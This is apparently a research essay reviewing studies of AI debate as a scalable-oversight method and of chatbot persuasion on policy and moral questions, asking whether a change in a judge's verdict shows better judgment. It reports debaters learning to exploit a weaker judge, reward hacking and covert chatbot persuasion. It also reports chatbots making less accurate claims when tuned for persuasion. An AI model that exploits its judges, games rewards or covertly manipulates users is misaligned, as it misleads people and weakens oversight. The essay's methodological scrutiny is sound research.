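Carro and colleagues compared accuracy before and after within each group. They found a statistically significant gain with debate (p = 0.028) but no significant change with consultancy (p = 1.0). Bland and Altman warn against comparing groups indirectly in this way. Carro and colleagues' methods include direct tests between protocols, but for human judges they report only one, between two forms of debate. They describe randomly assigning participants to questions, not to protocols, and average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. The groups may therefore have differed in ways that adjusting for first verdicts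 does not remove.

The other two debate groups suggest that the 16-point gain was partly luck. Across the debate groups, accuracy among the 324 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again rose about 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 beneficial flips and 25 harmful ones. The group that later talked with AI models had gained only 3.8 points before that discussion began.

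Judges who were more confident after a debate were also more often right. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all final verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. But confidence can also rise without any improvement in accuracy, as it did under consultancy.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the 57.6% for people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. The evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, and 58.4% was not significantly above chance.

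### Language models as judges

Models made up the second set of judges. The table orders five of them, with no assigned beliefs, by flip rate.

| Judge model | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Flip rate | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 3.0% | +3.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 7.6% | +5.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 9.6% | −1.5 points |
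| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10.7% | −0.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 11.6% | −6.3 points |

The two models that changed their verdicts least were the only ones whose accuracy improved. Five models are too few to establish a rule, and only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's loss was just short of significance (p = 0.068). It also lost accuracy under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and its final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

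Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy but raised people's, and starting accuracy explains much of the difference. Debate corrected 5 of the model's 28 wrong verdicts (18%) and overturned 17 of its 162 right ones (10%). The model was more likely to change a wrong verdict than a right one, but its accuracy fell because so few of its verdicts were wrong to begin with. Among the 324 people, debate corrected 35% of wrong verdicts and overturned 16% of right ones, and accuracy rose by 10 points. At those rates, it would have fallen by about 8 points if people had started at 85%, as the model did. This calculation is only a guide, since a strong model's wrong verdicts may be unusually hard to correct.

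Carro and colleagues offer a related explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. These models probably knew most of the relevant facts already.

Three smaller open-source models became less accurate after debate. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, though neither drop was statistically significant. A large part of the movement came from the order of the arguments. Each debate appeared once with the correct side first and once with it second. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

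Both versions used the same arguments, so argument quality cannot explain these gaps. A study that always put the correct side first would have found that debate improved Llama's judgment. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect when tested with assigned beliefs, so controlling for order matters more for some judges than for others.

### What implanting a prior does

Starting accuracy was high, so debate had few wrong beliefs to correct. Carro and colleagues therefore also tested models with assigned beliefs. They put each belief in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

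| Judge model | Before debate, no assigned belief | True belief, before and after debate | False belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

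Debate moved GPT-5.2 strongly toward whichever belief the researchers had assigned. Its accuracy rose 13 points in one group and fell 11 in the other, so the average over both rose by only one point. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern more weakly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate with either belief.

Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. When its assigned belief was true, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75%, and when the belief was false, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21%. A single advocate seems to have pulled the model away from its assigned belief whether that belief was right or wrong. The judge again flipped more often under consultancy (24% and 26% in the two groups) than under debate (10% and 18%).

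A belief assigned in a prompt is not an "unaided" prior in the usual sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct statement 91.8% of the time without an assigned belief and 3.5% of the time with a false one. The prompt is unlikely to have erased what the model learned in training, so the 3.5% probably measures how well the model played its assigned role. After the debate, accuracy rose to 20.2%, which was 17 points above the assigned-belief baseline but 72 points below the model's unaided accuracy. The rise may mean that the debate persuaded the model, or that the model partly dropped the role.

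The instruction also stayed in place when the model answered again, so the pre-post design compared two instructed verdicts. This comparison can show how debate affects a model playing a mistaken judge. A researcher would need evidence that the implanted belief works like a real one to interpret a change in verdict as the correction of a sincere mistake.

Some evidence suggests that more movement does not go with more accuracy. Models' answers to the specific question matched their assigned general beliefs 87% of the time, while people's answers matched their real general beliefs 67% of the time. In the panel experiments described below, Claude Sonnet 4's confidence was 10.0 points higher when an answer fit the assigned belief, but only 3.5 points higher when the answer was correct.

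Carro and colleagues also tried altering the internal activity of the three open-source models while they produced an answer. On its own, this method gave the intended answer only 58% of the time, compared with 76% to 79% for methods that included a belief in the prompt. It also made Gemma less accurate even when the researchers tried to induce a true belief, so it changed more than the belief.

Rahman and colleagues gave each model judge a fuller profile, with the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of one of their human participants. After debates in which the debaters knew the profile, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. But they reached the same verdict as the person they imitated in only 66.1% of debates, where chance agreement is about 50% because there are two possible verdicts. GPT-4o without a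 profile matched people slightly more often, at 67.9%. A profile may make a model a better judge, but the model's prior is a poor substitute for that of the person described.

### When judges persuade one another

In some of Carro and colleagues' experiments, a panel of judges discussed the question after reading the debate. More movement went with more accuracy in one case and with less accuracy in others.

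In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority switched sides 25.1% of the time when no consensus was required and 53.8% of the time when it was. During discussion, the accuracy of the group verdict fell from 49.0% to 44.0% in the consensus panels (p = 0.022), while individual accuracy hardly changed in the other panels. The consensus requirement increased switching by giving judges a reason to agree that had nothing to do with which answer was correct.

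In panels of seven that mixed several kinds of model with different demographic profiles, 16.2% of judges changed their verdicts during discussion, and accuracy rose by 6.0 points. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 9.9% changed their verdicts, and accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, while different models can supply facts or objections that the others missed. The experiment varied the models and the profiles together, so it can't show which of them helped.

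Discussing the question with one another after a debate did not make people more accurate. Beneficial flips made up 4.7% and harmful flips 5.5%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### Comparing debate with a direct answer

Kenton and colleagues take their direct-question baseline from fresh copies of the judge model that see no arguments. The accuracy gain is the accuracy of copies that read a debate or a consultancy minus the accuracy of this baseline. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many verdicts flipped, but researchers can count the flips by comparing the two groups' answers to each question.

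The baseline matters because debate can lead to higher accuracy than consultancy without being better than having no advocates. For mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Debate had raised accuracy by only 6.9 points from the baseline, and most of the rest of the gap arose because consultancy lowered accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues found that debate generally led to more accurate judgments than consultancy. Debate also improved on the judge's direct answer when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, but it did not do so consistently when debaters and judge had the same information. It could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

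Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their results. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn much from them, while the open-source models may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. People don't fit this account well, since they were presumably at the largest disadvantage and still benefited. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that models may handle direct questions better because their training includes many such questions and few debates. If so, a drop from the baseline could partly reflect the unfamiliar task.

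### More persuasive debaters and more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues reported the best-known case of persuasion and accuracy rising together. Their debaters had read a story that the judge could not see, and could support their arguments with verified quotes from it. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive without using the answer key, judges became more accurate.

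This result depended on having an opponent. Suppose a consultant defends the correct answer half the time, and convinces the judge 60% of the time when right and 40% when wrong. The judge is then right 60% of the time. If the consultant becomes more skilled and both rates rise by 20 points, judges move further toward the consultant's answer but are still right only 60% of the time. If both rates reach 100%, accuracy falls to 50%.

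When both debaters become more skilled, the judge benefits if the added skill helps the one defending the correct answer more. This was likely in debates about a story hidden from the judges. A skilled debater with the correct answer could find passages that supported it, while an equally skilled opponent had to explain those passages away. The judges also knew little about the story, so they could learn a lot from the debates. With starting accuracy near 50%, accuracy would rise even if the debates corrected only modestly more judges than they misled.

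Hiding the text from judges is not enough to make debate improve their accuracy. Carro and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues in which short debates without full access to the information did not help people answer similar reading questions.

Research from 2025 and 2026 clarifies when debate helps. It helped people with strong views on COVID-19, and it helped people with the science and technology questions even though those debaters had no special text. Carro and colleagues also cite Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), who found that debate helped only when the debaters could classify answers better than the judge. It had little effect on code and logic tasks where they lacked this advantage.

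Other researchers have used judges' verdicts to train the debaters, which is a harder test of the link between persuasion and truth. Carro and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge, accuracy on mathematical reasoning improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A later study by Kenton and different colleagues (2026) found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on an AI model's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

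## What do policy persuasion studies take a shift to show?

On policy questions with no established correct answer, such as whether the American minimum wage should be $15 an hour, persuasion researchers mostly use the shift to measure an advocate's influence. When the advocate is an AI system, they often describe that influence as a risk.

Four recent projects take this approach. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot more persuasive in experiments on British political issues. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models with one another and with campaign advertisements. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, ranging from ordinary survey participants to world champion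 debaters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot, which for some of them argued covertly about an economic policy.

| Study | Prior | Control group | Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Own earlier rating | No persuasive conversation | Agreement from 0 to 100 | 9.4 points |
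| Chen and colleagues, second experiment | Own earlier answer, which decided the chatbot's side | Unrelated video | Five-point agreement scale, also recoded as yes or no | 12 to 19 points on the yes-or-no version, depending on the model |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Own earlier rating | Chat with an AI about a nonpolitical topic | Agreement from 0 to 100 | 13.9 points for AI, 4.7 to 9.7 for groups of people |
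| Velez and colleagues | Own earlier view, which decided the chatbot's side | Unmodified chatbot | Attitude in standard deviations, also expressed as a yes-or-no answer | 1 point for covert persuasion, 21 for one open conversation |

A "point" means different things in different rows. In the two studies with a 0–100 scale, an effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 steps or that a tenth of the participants moved from one end to the other. In the other two, it means that the share of people on the chatbot's side rose by 10 percentage points. These two measures can give quite different figures for the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most persuasive model in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, changed the share of people on its side by 18.7 points but the average answer by only 0.58 on the five-point scale, or 14% of the scale's length.

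The researchers mainly draw conclusions about influence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's persuasiveness depends more on training and instructions aimed at persuasion, which raised it by up to 51% and 27% respectively, than on the model's size or the information it has about the user. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that AI out-persuades even expert humans in text conversations, though its advantage over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and as slowly as they did.

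Chen and colleagues conclude that recent models persuade better than campaign advertisements and may threaten democratic societies. On one immigration policy, chatbots raised support by 20 points and a video advertisement by 13.5. The video lasted 43 seconds, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns, so the comparison is between whole formats and doesn't control for the amount of argument.

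These conclusions don't depend on whether participants' views got better or worse, and a large shift is no more evidence of harm than of benefit. Chen and colleagues call persuasion a legitimate part of democracy and see the danger in particular uses, such as foreign interference and large-scale misinformation. Researchers can't identify those uses from the size of the shift, because they need to know who is persuading and with what claims.

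### Arguing against the starting view

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had every chatbot argue the same side of each issue, against a $15 minimum wage and for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. In the second, with 6,157 people, each chatbot argued against whatever view the participant had given beforehand, so supporters of the $15 minimum wage heard the case against it.

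Choosing the side this way makes a control group essential, because regression to the mean then looks like persuasion, as in the earlier example with ratings. With yes-or-no answers, people who first support a policy can only stay put or move toward opposition, so every changed answer counts in the chatbot's favor. If ten of 100 supporters would have answered differently on a second try anyway, the measured shift would be 10 points even if the chatbot's arguments had no effect. The same happens when initial opponents switch to support.

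In the control group as a whole, these two kinds of change would cancel out, so researchers have to compare people who started on the same side. Chen and colleagues estimated effects separately for initial supporters and initial opponents, comparing each group with people who watched an unrelated video.

The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment also argued against each person's earlier view, so the comparison with people who used an unmodified chatbot over the same eight weeks is just as necessary.

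A control group can matter even when nobody selects the arguments by starting view. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, asked 835 Americans for their opinions on ten issues before and after they read a text on each. The average opinion moved by 0.056 on the study's scale after neutral texts and by 0.055 after persuasive texts that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader. Calculated from the published means and standard deviations, the GPT-4 shift is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, so researchers without a control group would have reported a clear persuasive effect. Texts from a smaller model trained on persuasive arguments produced a shift of 0.178, but the shift after neutral texts was nearly a third as large.

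### More persuasion and less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also checked the accuracy of what their chatbots told people. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. On a sample of messages, the AI's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The share of accurate claims was often lower where persuasion was stronger. Chatbots instructed to use facts and evidence were more persuasive than those instructed just to persuade (10.6 points against 8.3). But with the facts-and-evidence instructions, only 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the model or its training.

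| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Open-source models send the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Open-source models train on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

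Among open-source models given the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy therefore depends on how developers make a model more persuasive.

This result gives a reason to doubt that a larger shift is a sign of better judgment. If people moved further because they had better grounds for their views, the methods that moved them further should have given them information at least as reliable as the other methods did, but several gave them less reliable information. Ranking the two versions of GPT-4o by shift would favor the one that made many more false claims.

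Still, participants may have heard more true claims as well. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, chatbots made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive combinations, compared with 5 and 1 across all conditions. Whether participants ended up better informed depends on what they remembered and believed, which claim ratings don't measure.

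The inaccurate claims may be a side effect of making many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found some support for this. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than under the ordinary instructions to use facts and evidence. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all their conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

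Even a chatbot that made only accurate claims could leave people with an unsound view of a policy. An advocate of a higher minimum wage could cite correct figures about pay and omit correct figures about jobs, while an opponent did the reverse. Every claim would pass a fact-check, but the two audiences' views would still diverge. Even someone with all the figures must decide how much a raise for one worker matters compared with a lost job for another, which a fact-checker can't settle. A false statistic can also lead someone to support a sensible policy.

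### Where influence becomes a claim about information

The researchers come closest to treating a shift as an improvement when they explain why it happened. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion across groups of human and AI persuaders. They infer that AI persuasion might leave citizens "better informed" because it works by delivering a lot of information.

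The researchers attach three conditions to this: the information has to be accurate, people have to be able to absorb it, and it has to be better than what they would have heard otherwise. Political advocacy is often selective or misleading, so even an imperfect chatbot might improve on it, though it might also be worse. The researchers' data give little reason to assume that the information is accurate, since some models were more accurate than the human persuaders but others were far less accurate.

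Participants were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' reports of learning something are therefore weak evidence that the shift reflects knowledge.

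David Rand, a senior author of several of these experiments, draws a related conclusion in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Chatbots told not to use facts were much less persuasive, and Rand takes this as evidence against the idea that partisans ignore facts that conflict with their identities. The result suggests that people respond to what looks like evidence, but to be better informed, they would also have to respond more to true evidence than to false evidence.

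How much information matters varies between experiments. Chen and colleagues used the same instructions to rely on facts and found no overall advantage. The instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Across conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with opinion change, while urging people to act, such as by signing a petition or calling a representative, had the strongest association of ten strategies. An appeal to act doesn't give new information about whether the policy is good. But the chatbots may have made such appeals mostly to people who already seemed to agree, so the association doesn't show that the appeals changed anyone's mind.

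### How long the influence lasts

When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues surveyed participants again a month after the conversations, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up after five to ten months, and 2,782 people answered. Among them, the effect of talking with AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking with a human persuader from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

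Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that people who were answering carelessly, or saying what they thought the researchers wanted, would be unlikely to show an effect months later. Lasting effects are therefore evidence that opinions really changed. They don't show whether the change was for the better, because people can remember a false statistic for as long as a true one. A fading effect is just as ambiguous, because participants may have forgotten good arguments, or they may have met the other side's arguments and corrected a mistake.

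Changing people's opinions may also have little effect on what they do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) as evidence that effects on attitudes and behavior can be uncorrelated. They therefore tested donations separately by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a nonpolitical chat, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants received another bonus about four and a half months later.

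Velez and colleagues question whether persuasive chatbot conversations would happen often outside experiments. Their covert chatbot argued against a person's view on an economic policy only when the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users argue about politics.

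The covert effect reflects both how convincing the arguments were and the fact that the topic rarely came up, whereas everyone assigned to the open conversation was supposed to discuss the policy. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The comparison therefore doesn't show that covert arguments are less convincing than open ones when people encounter them. These differences matter little for predicting a chatbot's influence in ordinary use, which was the researchers' main concern, but they matter more for studying how people evaluate arguments, because a tiny shift could mean that people resisted the arguments or hardly saw them.

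### Movement toward either side

If the same system can move comparable people toward either side of a policy, readers can't tell from the size of the shift which side is right. Suppose half of a population supports a policy. After talking with a chatbot that argues for it, 60% of one randomly chosen group support it. After talking with one that argues against it, 40% of another randomly chosen group do. Both chatbots produced a 10-point shift, but if one side is right, only one of them moved people toward it.

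The argument can be made more general. Let R be the average shift toward the chatbot's side when that side is right, and W the average shift when it is wrong. If chatbots argue each side equally often, then:

average shift toward the chatbot's side = (R + W) ÷ 2

average gain in correct verdicts = (R − W) ÷ 2

Policy persuasion studies measure the average shift. If R and W are both 10 points, the average shift is 10 and the gain is zero. If R is 14 and W is 6, the average shift is still 10, but the gain is 4 points. If R is 6 and W is 14, the average shift is again 10, but people lose 4 points. As with the consultants in the previous section, making a chatbot more persuasive helps people only if it raises R more than W.

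There is evidence that chatbots can shift people's opinions in either direction. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), participants talked with voice chatbots that took opposite positions on whether something had gone "too far" or "not far enough." On a scale from −5 to 5, the "not far enough" chatbot shifted opinions by 0.96 toward its position relative to a control group, and the "too far" chatbot shifted them by 0.38 toward its own. The researchers had not told either chatbot to persuade anyone.

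Chen and colleagues' second experiment also produced movement toward both sides of both policies. The figures below are simple averages of their estimates for the four models.

| Policy | Chatbot's side | Shift in share of people | Shift on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for illegal immigrants | For | 25 points | 0.73 |
| In-state tuition for illegal immigrants | Against | 7 points | 0.24 |
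| $15 minimum wage | For | 17 points | 0.43 |
| $15 minimum wage | Against | 13 points | 0.64 |

The people in these rows were not fully comparable because initial opponents heard the case for each policy and initial supporters heard the case against it. The experiment shows that the same models can weaken both support and opposition, but not that they can move the same kind of person equally far in either direction.

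The shifts are also very unequal. On tuition, the case for the policy moved people more than three times as far as the case against it. The side with the larger shift does not necessarily have the better arguments, and Chen and colleagues offer several other explanations. Models may argue better for liberal positions, people who start with conservative positions may be easier to persuade, or the pattern may come from the choice of issues or from who volunteers for online surveys. The quality of advocacy does seem to differ by side in some experiments. According to Vanguard, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, which Rand attributes to their training data.

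On the minimum wage, all four models appear more persuasive for the policy when the researchers count people who changed sides, but more persuasive against it when they average answers on the five-point scale. Only the average captures moves from strong to weak support. The estimates for initial opponents of the policy are imprecise, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, a difference between two shifts that changes sign with the scoring rule is poor evidence about a policy's merits.

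People may also resist movement in some directions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI was told either to strengthen or to weaken participants' existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident. A chatbot that argues against everyone's starting view may therefore pull both sides toward the middle.

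If the evidence on a policy is evenly balanced, someone who is 90% sure it would work and someone who is 90% sure it would fail are both overconfident, and both would judge better after moving toward 50%. If the evidence strongly favors the policy, the same shifts would make the opponent more accurate and the supporter less accurate. The shifts would be the same size in either case, so a researcher would need separate evidence about the policy to tell which of them were improvements.

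## What do moral persuasion studies take a shift to show?

Moral questions usually have no answer key either. They also give fact-checkers less to check than policy questions do, because researchers typically write a short scenario and stipulate its facts. Some researchers treat a shift in moral ratings as evidence that chatbots can manipulate people's values. Others use moral verdicts to compare debaters, or to test whether reasons change people's minds at all.

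### A chatbot that argued against the first rating

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a judge takes a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating a scenario, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the same scenario again.

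In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating. In the other four, a second chatbot made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios a third time.

The persuading chatbot chose its side based on the participant's first rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for example by pointing to pressures the wrongdoer may have faced, and for strictness if the rating was below 5, for example by pointing to foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a side at random. It was instructed not to reveal which side it was arguing for.

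| Scenarios | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading chatbot, first rating below 5 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Persuading chatbot, first rating above 5 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row covers only 26 people, because the other 21 rated none of their four persuaded scenarios below 5. Teng and colleagues conclude that brief conversations can change core moral values in either direction for at least two weeks. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the persuasion attempt, because participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. That is weak evidence, because someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader.

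### Persuasion or regression to the mean

Low ratings rose and high ratings fell, as they would from regression to the mean. The stable small-talk average doesn't rule out regression, because it combines high and low first ratings, whose changes could cancel out.

The study's main index has a related flaw. For the persuaded scenarios, it counts movement toward the chatbot's goal as positive, whether the rating rises or falls, and divides that movement by the first rating. For the small-talk scenarios, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. In the invented example below, two ratings drift toward an average of 5 without persuasion.

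| First rating | Second rating | Score if the scenario was in the persuasion condition | Score if it was in the small-talk condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| 7 | 6.6 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Average | | +0.10 | +0.04 |

Persuasion would appear to work better than small talk, even though neither had any influence. The actual scores right after the conversations were 0.09 for persuasion and −0.02 for small talk. Two weeks later, they were 0.16 and 0.03.

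Teng and colleagues make a much better comparison in a supplementary analysis, where they split the small-talk scenarios at the midpoint and compare high ratings with high ratings and low with low. Ratings changed significantly more between the first and second rating in the persuaded scenarios than in the small-talk scenarios, both for high ratings (p = 0.045) and for low ones (p = 0.008). Ratings did not change significantly in either half of the small-talk scenarios.

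Regression is therefore unlikely to explain all of the immediate shift, since people can probably remember a rating they gave five minutes earlier, which leaves little room for random change. The evidence is still modest because the result for high ratings barely reaches statistical significance, the comparison for low ratings includes only about 23 people, and splitting at the midpoint does not ensure that the two sets of ratings started equally far from it.

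The check on the two-week effect is less convincing because it compares the third rating only with the second. Over that period, high small-talk ratings fell significantly (p = 0.005), while high persuaded ratings stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion lasted independently of regression, but the same pattern would appear if the effect had vanished. Suppose both sets of ratings start at 7.5. Persuasion lowers one set to 7.0, where it stays. The other set is still at 7.5 after the small talk, then regresses to 7.0 over the next two weeks. Only the small-talk set fell between the second and third ratings, yet both sets end at 7.0, so no effect of persuasion remains. Measuring a lasting effect requires comparing the total change since the first rating.

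By a rough calculation, regression to the mean could account for around two-thirds of the two-week shift. With the correlation of 0.66 from *How stable are moral judgments*, the high ratings would fall by about 0.5 points toward the overall average of 6.06 without any persuasion, and the low ratings would rise by about 1.0. The high ratings actually fell by 0.7 and the low ratings rose by 1.5. The correlation may differ for these scenarios and this scale. Regression could also explain why the effect seemed to grow over the two weeks, as people forgot their earlier ratings, though the growth was not statistically significant.

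Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The chatbot chose which way to argue based on the immorality rating, so regression to the mean should inflate its apparent effect on punishment ratings less. The effect on punishment was less consistent, and the main index showed no significant effect after two weeks. This is consistent with regression having inflated the immorality results, but also with Teng and colleagues' explanation that they had instructed the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, not punishment.

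Small talk about pets also doesn't control for the effect of thinking about the scenario. The persuading chatbot asked participants to explain their ratings, which can affect those ratings without any persuasion. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports the effect described in its title. It also reviews experiments on time pressure, which made people less willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good in some studies, more willing in others, and had no effect in still others.

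### A direction chosen without regard to merit

Even if persuasion caused the whole shift, the shift would not show that participants judged better, because the chatbot's rule for which way to argue did not depend on the merits of the case. Someone who gave the judge's conduct a 7 heard reasons to think it less serious, while someone who gave it a 3 heard reasons to think it more serious. Either person's move in the intended direction counts in the chatbot's favor on the index. But if the best rating is 8, the first person has moved away from it, and if it is 2, the second person has.

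The rule pulls people toward the middle of the scale, so it would tend to improve their judgments if 5 were close to the best rating for most scenarios. But Teng and colleagues chose scenarios that an earlier group had rated near the midpoint on average, to leave room for movement in both directions. That makes 5 close to the average opinion, but the average opinion may be wrong, and opinions within that group varied widely (standard deviations of 2.0 to 2.8 points). The chatbot's instructions described the goal as making a rating "more justified and more reflective," but the index measures only movement in the assigned direction.

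For the same reason, the shift does not show that participants' judgments got worse. Secret persuasion may be objectionable whichever direction it moves ratings, but that is an objection to the method. A person's rating may also change without a change in their values. For example, if the chatbot leads someone to imagine that no other judge was available, they may rate the conduct as less immoral while caring about impartial courts as much as before.

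Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, draw a stronger conclusion from advice that was similarly unconnected to merit. They found that ChatGPT's moral advice was inconsistent but still influenced people's judgments, even when people knew it came from a chatbot. Participants also underestimated this influence. Krügel and colleagues accept that consistent advice might improve moral judgment, but conclude that ChatGPT threatens to corrupt it.

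Inconsistent advice gives a reason to doubt that people who follow it will improve. If a question has a single right answer and an adviser recommends both answers, at least one recommendation is wrong. It is harder to establish whether people end up worse off. As with the COVID-19 consultants, that depends partly on how many people start out right, and researchers can't count them without an answer key. "Corrupt" is easier to defend as a criticism of how people reach their judgments, since they are letting an arbitrary source influence them.

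### Debates with no record of the judge's prior

Some researchers who study moral debate write about persuasion without measuring a shift in the judge's verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate 145 subjective questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a study that preceded their supersonic flight experiment. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a high-school teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

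The researchers first asked each debater for its own view several times. Before some debates, they described the judge to a model as someone likely to disagree with its view, then let the model choose which side to defend. In one example, the model put duty ahead of retribution, and the researchers described the judge as a vindictive person inclined toward vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side that would suit such a judge, but they rarely switched when they received no description.

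Only the debaters received these descriptions. The actual judge was instructed to be objective and had no assigned personality. Carro and colleagues did not record the verdicts it would give without seeing any arguments in this study, and they leave measuring judges' priors to future work. They call a debater "persuasive" if it often won the judge's verdict. They report win rates and Elo ratings, which convert each debater's wins and losses into a single score. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning.

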